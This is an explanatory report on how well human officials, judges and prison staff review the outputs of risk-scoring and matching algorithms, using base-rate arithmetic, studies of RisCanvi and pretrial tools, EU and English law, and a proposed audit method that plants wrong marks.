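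The official should start by checking the information the system was given. They should check whether the photograph is the claimant's, and whether the "other" claimant is the same person's old record under a former name that the office already knows about. These checks take a few minutes and may settle the matter.

If they don't, the official needs to know how many matches are true. In this invented example, the office has 20,000 new claimants a year, of whom 20 are claiming twice. The system detects 95 per cent of those 20 and wrongly reports a match for 1 per cent of everyone else.

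| | "Match" | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming twice | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not claiming twice | 200 | 19,780 | 19,980 |
| Total | 219 | 19,781 | 20,000 |

As with the "high risk" marks earlier, the vendor's accuracy figure is true but misleading. Only 19 of the 219 matches, or about 9 per cent, are correct. The other 200 people have done nothing wrong. They outnumber the correct matches because the system wrongly matches 1 per cent of a very large group and correctly matches 95 per cent of a very small one.

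The match still raises the chance that this person is claiming twice, from one in 1,000 to about one in 12, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If 2,000 of the 20,000 claimants were claiming twice, the same system would produce 1,900 correct matches and 180 wrong ones, so about 91 per cent of its matches would be right.

The share of an AI's warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is in the group tested. *Prospective assessment of breast lesions AI classification model* reports that an AI for ultrasound images detected 116 of 124 cancers and wrongly flagged 32 of 168 harmless lesions. More than four in ten lesions in the test set were cancers, and 78 per cent of the lesions the AI flagged were cancers. If it kept the same error rates in a group where one lesion in 100 was a cancer, only about 5 per cent of the lesions it flagged would be cancers.

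The official can skip this calculation and ask the office, "Of the last 100 matches, how many turned out to be the same person?" The answer has to come from investigations that would have revealed a wrong match as well as a right one. Counting how often officials confirmed a match isn't enough, because they may have confirmed it because of the label.

Next, the official should look for evidence the system didn't have. Suppose the two claims list the same phone number, and that 60 per cent of pairs of claims made by the same person do so, but only 2 per cent of pairs made by different people. About 11 of the 19 correct matches would share a number, as would about four of the 200 wrong ones. The chance that the match is correct would be roughly 74 per cent.

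That figure is probably too high, because the people the system confuses aren't typical pairs of claimants. Many could be brothers or sisters, who look alike and may share a phone. If 20 per cent of the wrong matches (40 of them) shared a number, the chance would be only about 22 per cent. Before relying on a piece of evidence, the official should ask whether the cause of the false match could also have produced that evidence. Asking both claimants to come to the office at the same time is a much better test, since one person can't attend as two.

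An official can't test a "high risk" label in the same way, because it predicts something that hasn't happened yet. The official should ask what the system predicts, over what period, and how often it happens to people with this label. If 30 per cent of them miss a repayment within a year, the label may be accurate for the group even though 70 per cent will repay on time. The official can still check the facts and look for missing information, such as the hospital's letter, but can't tell from the 30 per cent whether this claimant will miss a repayment.

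*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that when AI sorts scans by risk, a radiologist who reads a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change how readily they report one. An official who reviews only flagged files could similarly lose sight of how rare double claims are. To counter this, the office can print on each file the share of past matches that proved correct, or mix in some files without a match.

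When the checks are inconclusive, the official should be able to record "cannot tell" and pass the file to someone who can find out more. Providing that option may not be enough, since the people answering questions about films hardly used it once they could consult AI. The form could therefore ask what evidence, other than the label, supports the match. If the official has none, the match stays unconfirmed and the office keeps paying the claimant while it investigates.

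## Testing human review in courts and public offices

RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool that Agudo and colleagues simulated, estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, become violent in prison or break the terms of prison leave. Staff assess each inmate about every six months against a list of risk factors, and a program converts their entries into a rating of low, medium or high. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 of the staff act as "validators", who accept or change the rating.

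Reported figures suggest that this review rarely changes the tool's result. Agudo and colleagues cite Saura and Aragó (2021) for the claim that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that validators reach the same result as the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases. Agudo and colleagues also write that only 18 per cent of the inmates the tool classified as high risk went on to reoffend. Officials would be deferring too much if they almost never departed from a tool that was usually wrong, but these figures don't prove that this happens in Catalonia.

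### What the RisCanvi figures leave out

In *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, Martínez Garay (2016) calculated the 18 per cent from a study of people who finished a prison sentence in 2010. The study followed them until the end of 2013 and counted those who returned to prison for a violent offence.

| RisCanvi rating | People | Reoffended violently | Share (per cent) |
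|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2 |
| Medium | 171 | 20 | 11.7 |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6 |
| Total | 648 | 70 | 10.8 |

The 18 per cent is the 54 reoffenders among the 301 people with a high *or medium* rating. Among those with a high rating, the share was 26 per cent. (AlgorithmWatch misreads another figure from the same study, reporting that 77 of every 100 people with a medium or high rating reoffended. In fact, 77 per cent of the violent reoffenders had received one of those ratings.)

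The 18 per cent figure excludes the low ratings, which were more than half of the total. Only 16 of the 347 people rated low reoffended violently, so validators who accepted a low rating were usually right.

The other 82 per cent of the medium and high ratings were not necessarily mistakes. A high rating means that someone belongs to a group with a raised risk, and people in that group reoffended nearly six times as often as people with a low rating. A validator who changed all 301 ratings to low would have made a correct yes-or-no forecast for 578 of the 648 people, compared with 385 for the tool, but would have missed every violent reoffender. To improve on the tool, validators would need a way to pick out the 54 reoffenders from the 301, and the figures don't show whether they had one.

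The two figures also come from different periods. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, lists revisions in 2011 and 2017, after the people in the study had left prison. The audit used newer data, on people released in 2015 and followed until 2020. The full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to 28 per cent of those who reoffended violently and to 10 per cent of those who did not. These percentages describe the algorithm's ratings, not what staff did with them.

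A rating can affect the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, notes that some inmates leave prison without a gradual release, particularly those whom staff consider more likely to reoffend. She also cites research in which people released gradually reoffended less. A high rating could make reoffending more likely if it delays gradual release and gradual release itself prevents crime, or less likely if it leads to effective treatment.

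Agreement between validators and the tool is also hard to interpret because staff supply the tool's inputs. A psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous may score the risk factors accordingly, and the program's rating will then partly reflect the psychologist's view. Accepting a rating is also different from acting on it. Camps says that an inmate with a low rating may still be kept in prison and one with a high rating may still leave.

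It is not known how often validators' ratings would differ from RisCanvi's if they had not seen the tool's ratings first. Seeing them has little effect on agreement if that rate is about 3 per cent, but a large effect if it is 25 per cent. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, experts working alone would sometimes give a higher rating than the tool, and the 3.2 per cent figure may mean that some of them drop that rating after seeing the tool's. This possibility is a reason to test for the tool's influence, but it does not show how large that influence is.

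The disagreement rate also leaves out inmates without a current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

### Judges who often disagree

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concluded that they have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools.

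Their strongest evidence is a randomised field trial with a sample of 1,891. Judges in the treatment group saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine factors, and followed them 70 per cent of the time. These judges released people who reoffended, and restricted people who would not have reoffended, at rates that did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

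Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure its influence. The similar error rates also do not show that judges ignored the score, because it could have corrected some errors and caused others, as may have happened in Vaccaro's experiment with COMPAS scores.

The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found an association between risk tools and lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63). In a court that would otherwise jail half its defendants, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the field trial deserves more weight.

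Judges may also follow a tool less as they get used to it. Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool in Virginia influenced judges less over time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, describe a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made risk assessment mandatory before trial. More defendants were released at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years as judges returned to their earlier habits.

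Judges may override a tool often without being good at finding its mistakes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia judges' departures from the tool were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

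Judges who resist a tool may still depend on someone else's recommendation. The review cites 1975 research in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

Most of this evidence comes from a few tools in the United States, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically. Judges also hear lawyers argue the case, and their secure positions make it easier to disagree with a tool. A benefits official with 40 files to clear by Friday has neither advantage, so the results for judges are weak evidence about benefits offices.

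### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow a machine's answer mainly when it agrees with what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested for it in two preregistered experiments with 1,509 participants. The participants made simulated employment decisions about school teachers in the Netherlands. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

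In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The later published version adds an experiment with civil servants, in which this pattern did not appear.

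Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but their test defines it as following an algorithm more than a person. People who followed wrong advice from both sources equally often would pass that test and could still make many mistakes. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, describes a similar result among doctors. Advice affected the quality of their diagnoses whether it was labeled as coming from AI or from a person. To learn whether its officials catch errors, an office has to count the errors they catch, because comparing two sources of advice won't show this.

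A risk score can also change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Their 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home improvement loans. In the pretrial task, seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan task, it made them more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent.

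Suppose an official normally gives a struggling family an advance payment if the chance of default is below 50 per cent. The official estimates one family's chance at 40 per cent, and the system's score is also 40 per cent. The score doesn't change the estimate, but seeing it may draw the official's attention to default and away from the family's need, and the official may refuse the advance. A test of how accurately officials predict default would not detect this. The office would have to compare how often officials grant an advance at the same estimated risk, with and without the score.

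### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a law authorises it. An office might think it avoids the rule by having an official confirm every mark.

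In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Barot, the Court concluded that the employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically relied on the score. The Court did not test how the employees would have decided without the score. It relied on the German court's account that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

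A high rate of agreement can therefore matter in law even when it doesn't prove that the machine influenced anyone. Before the SCHUFA ruling, the Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 had "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose output informs a decision without dictating it. The ruling narrows that hole, though a prison would still argue that its staff consider much more than the rating.

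Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

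These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the US case *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the judge violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, whose scoring method is secret, at his sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score, and reports containing a score must warn them about its limits, including that it describes groups, not individuals.

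None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A general warning reduced mistakes in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but many remained. Requiring reviewers to give independent reasons has a similar weakness, because someone who has seen "high risk" can usually find reasons for it in the file.

### The presumption that a computer works

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In criminal cases, a party that relied on a computer record used to have to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and the presumption has applied in these cases since the repeal took effect in 2000.

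Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches, in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon reported shortfalls in their accounts, and prosecutors treated these as evidence of theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could make it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining ones by statute in 2024.

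Defendants could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held most of the evidence they needed. A branch manager could say that the money had never gone missing, but couldn't search the supplier's fault records for the cause of the reported shortfall. A claimant who disputes a "high risk" mark is in much the same position if the office keeps no record of the system's errors or refuses to disclose it.

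In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed in April.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules rely on abilities people lack. He compared the requirements of 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. People often fail to recognise a wrong answer, and when they override a system, they often make the decision worse. Green adds that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe and by shifting blame from the agency that chose it to the official who failed to correct it.

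He would have agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Martínez Cristóbal reaches a similar conclusion about RisCanvi and VioGén, another Spanish risk tool. He argues that automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious make the AI Act's oversight requirement ineffective in practice. He relies on laws, technical evaluations and institutional documents, so he can show why officials might defer to the tools but not how often they do.

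Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but thinks institutions can compensate. He proposes designing oversight around distrust of the overseers, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold power. On this view, evidence that one reviewer works badly alone is a reason to check their work rather than abandon human review.

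A reviewer can also be useful without being good at spotting wrong predictions. The benefits official may be no better than the system at predicting who will miss a repayment, but can still correct a wrong address or read a hospital letter that the system never received. Green's argument is stronger against policies that expect the official to detect any kind of error than against those that give the official a limited task and the information to do it. Either way, the office needs evidence that its own reviewers can do the task.

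### Auditing the review

An auditor can start by using the office's records to calculate the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the human reviewer departs from the machine's answer. The auditor should calculate separate rates for raised and lowered marks. If officials change 5 per cent of marks and almost always raise them, they may be protecting themselves from blame, because people will notice if a claimant defaults after an official lowered the mark but may never learn that a claimant wrongly lost an advance payment.

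The auditor should also compare officials who receive similar files, preferably assigned at random. If one official changes 15 per cent of marks and another changes 1 per cent over several hundred files, they are not applying the same check. Small samples can mislead, since an official whose long-run rate is 5 per cent could easily change from two to nine marks in 100 files. Even a real difference doesn't show which official is better, as the study of 62 judges illustrates. To judge that, the auditor needs to know which overrides were right.

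The time spent on each case can show that an official did not review it. If an official needs at least four minutes to read a typical file but confirms half of the marks in under 30 seconds, they are not reading those files. Longer times are weaker evidence that the official checked properly, because a mark can still mislead someone who reads the whole file.

Next, the auditor should check what the form requires. Many forms let an official confirm a mark with one click but demand a written explanation for changing it. Such extra work discouraged rejections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Barot points out that responsibility can have a similar effect, because departing from the algorithm may seem risky to the person who will take the blame. The office could ask officials for one piece of evidence from the file both when they confirm a mark and when they change it. It could also give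 half of its officials the new form for a month and see whether they catch more errors than the other half.

Records alone can't show how many errors officials miss. To find out, the auditor can take closed files whose correct answers the office has established, put wrong marks on some of them, and mix all the files into the officials' ordinary work. The errors should resemble those the system makes, in both directions, and should not be much more common than usual, or officials will become suspicious. Most of the test files should have correct marks, so that an official can't do well by rejecting everything. Officials should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests, and no test decision should reach a real claimant.

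A second group of officials then judges the same files without any marks. This blind group's results show how difficult the files are, which the number of missed errors alone can't show.

In a hypothetical audit, an office uses 400 closed files, each either high risk or not. It puts a wrong mark on 40 and a correct mark on the other 360.

| | Right when the mark is wrong (40 files) | Right when the mark is correct (360 files) | Right in total (400 files) |
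|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who see the mark | 14 | 350 | 364 |
| Blind group | 28 | 288 | 316 |
| Accepting every mark | 0 | 360 | 360 |

Officials who saw the marks caught 14 of the 40 errors, or 35 per cent. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 50 per cent. The office would need about 350 planted errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. If each official judges several files, the office would need more, because one official's decisions tend to resemble each other.

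The blind group judged 28 of the same 40 files correctly, or 70 per cent, so the files were not too hard for most officials. Officials who saw the marks missed 26 errors. They would probably have missed about 12 of these anyway, and the other 14 are the net effect of seeing a wrong mark. The gap between the groups is 35 percentage points. Its true size could be anywhere from about 15 to 55, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the blind group had judged only 15 of the 40 correctly, the office should have looked first at its training or the quality of its files.

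The marks were still useful overall. Officials who saw them decided 364 of the 400 files correctly, compared with 316 for the blind group. But accepting every mark would have produced 360 correct decisions, so their review added only four. They corrected 14 wrong marks but rejected ten correct ones.

The group that saw the marks overrode 24 of 400, or 6 per cent. The blind group disagreed with the marks on 100 files, or 25 per cent. Seeing the marks therefore removed about three quarters of the disagreement, including half of the disagreement that would have corrected an error. Without the blind group for comparison, the low override rate might look like healthy agreement with a good system. The Catalan prison service could run the same test by having some validators rate inmates before seeing RisCanvi's ratings. Those validators would have to work from the interviews and records, because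 a colleague's completed list of risk factors would already suggest the answer.

The officials may still have given the marks about the right weight, but the audit shows how much their review protects against the system's errors. If the office has told claimants that a person checks every mark, it should also tell them that the person catches about a third of the wrong ones.

An auditor can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already noticed, and officials may work more carefully when they know they might be tested. The office can partly make up for these limits by hiding the machine's mark on a small random sample of live files until an official has recorded a judgment. Comparing the judgments with the marks shows how often officials currently disagree with the machine when they haven't seen its mark, and following up the disagreements may reveal errors that nobody thought to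 plant.

The auditor can use the same method to look for selective adherence. The office would put the same wrong "high risk" mark on two versions of a file that differ only in the claimant's name, and send them to different officials. If officials corrected 45 per cent of the wrong marks for names common in the majority and 25 per cent for names common in a minority, the review would be protecting the majority better than the minority. The office would need about 85 files of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.
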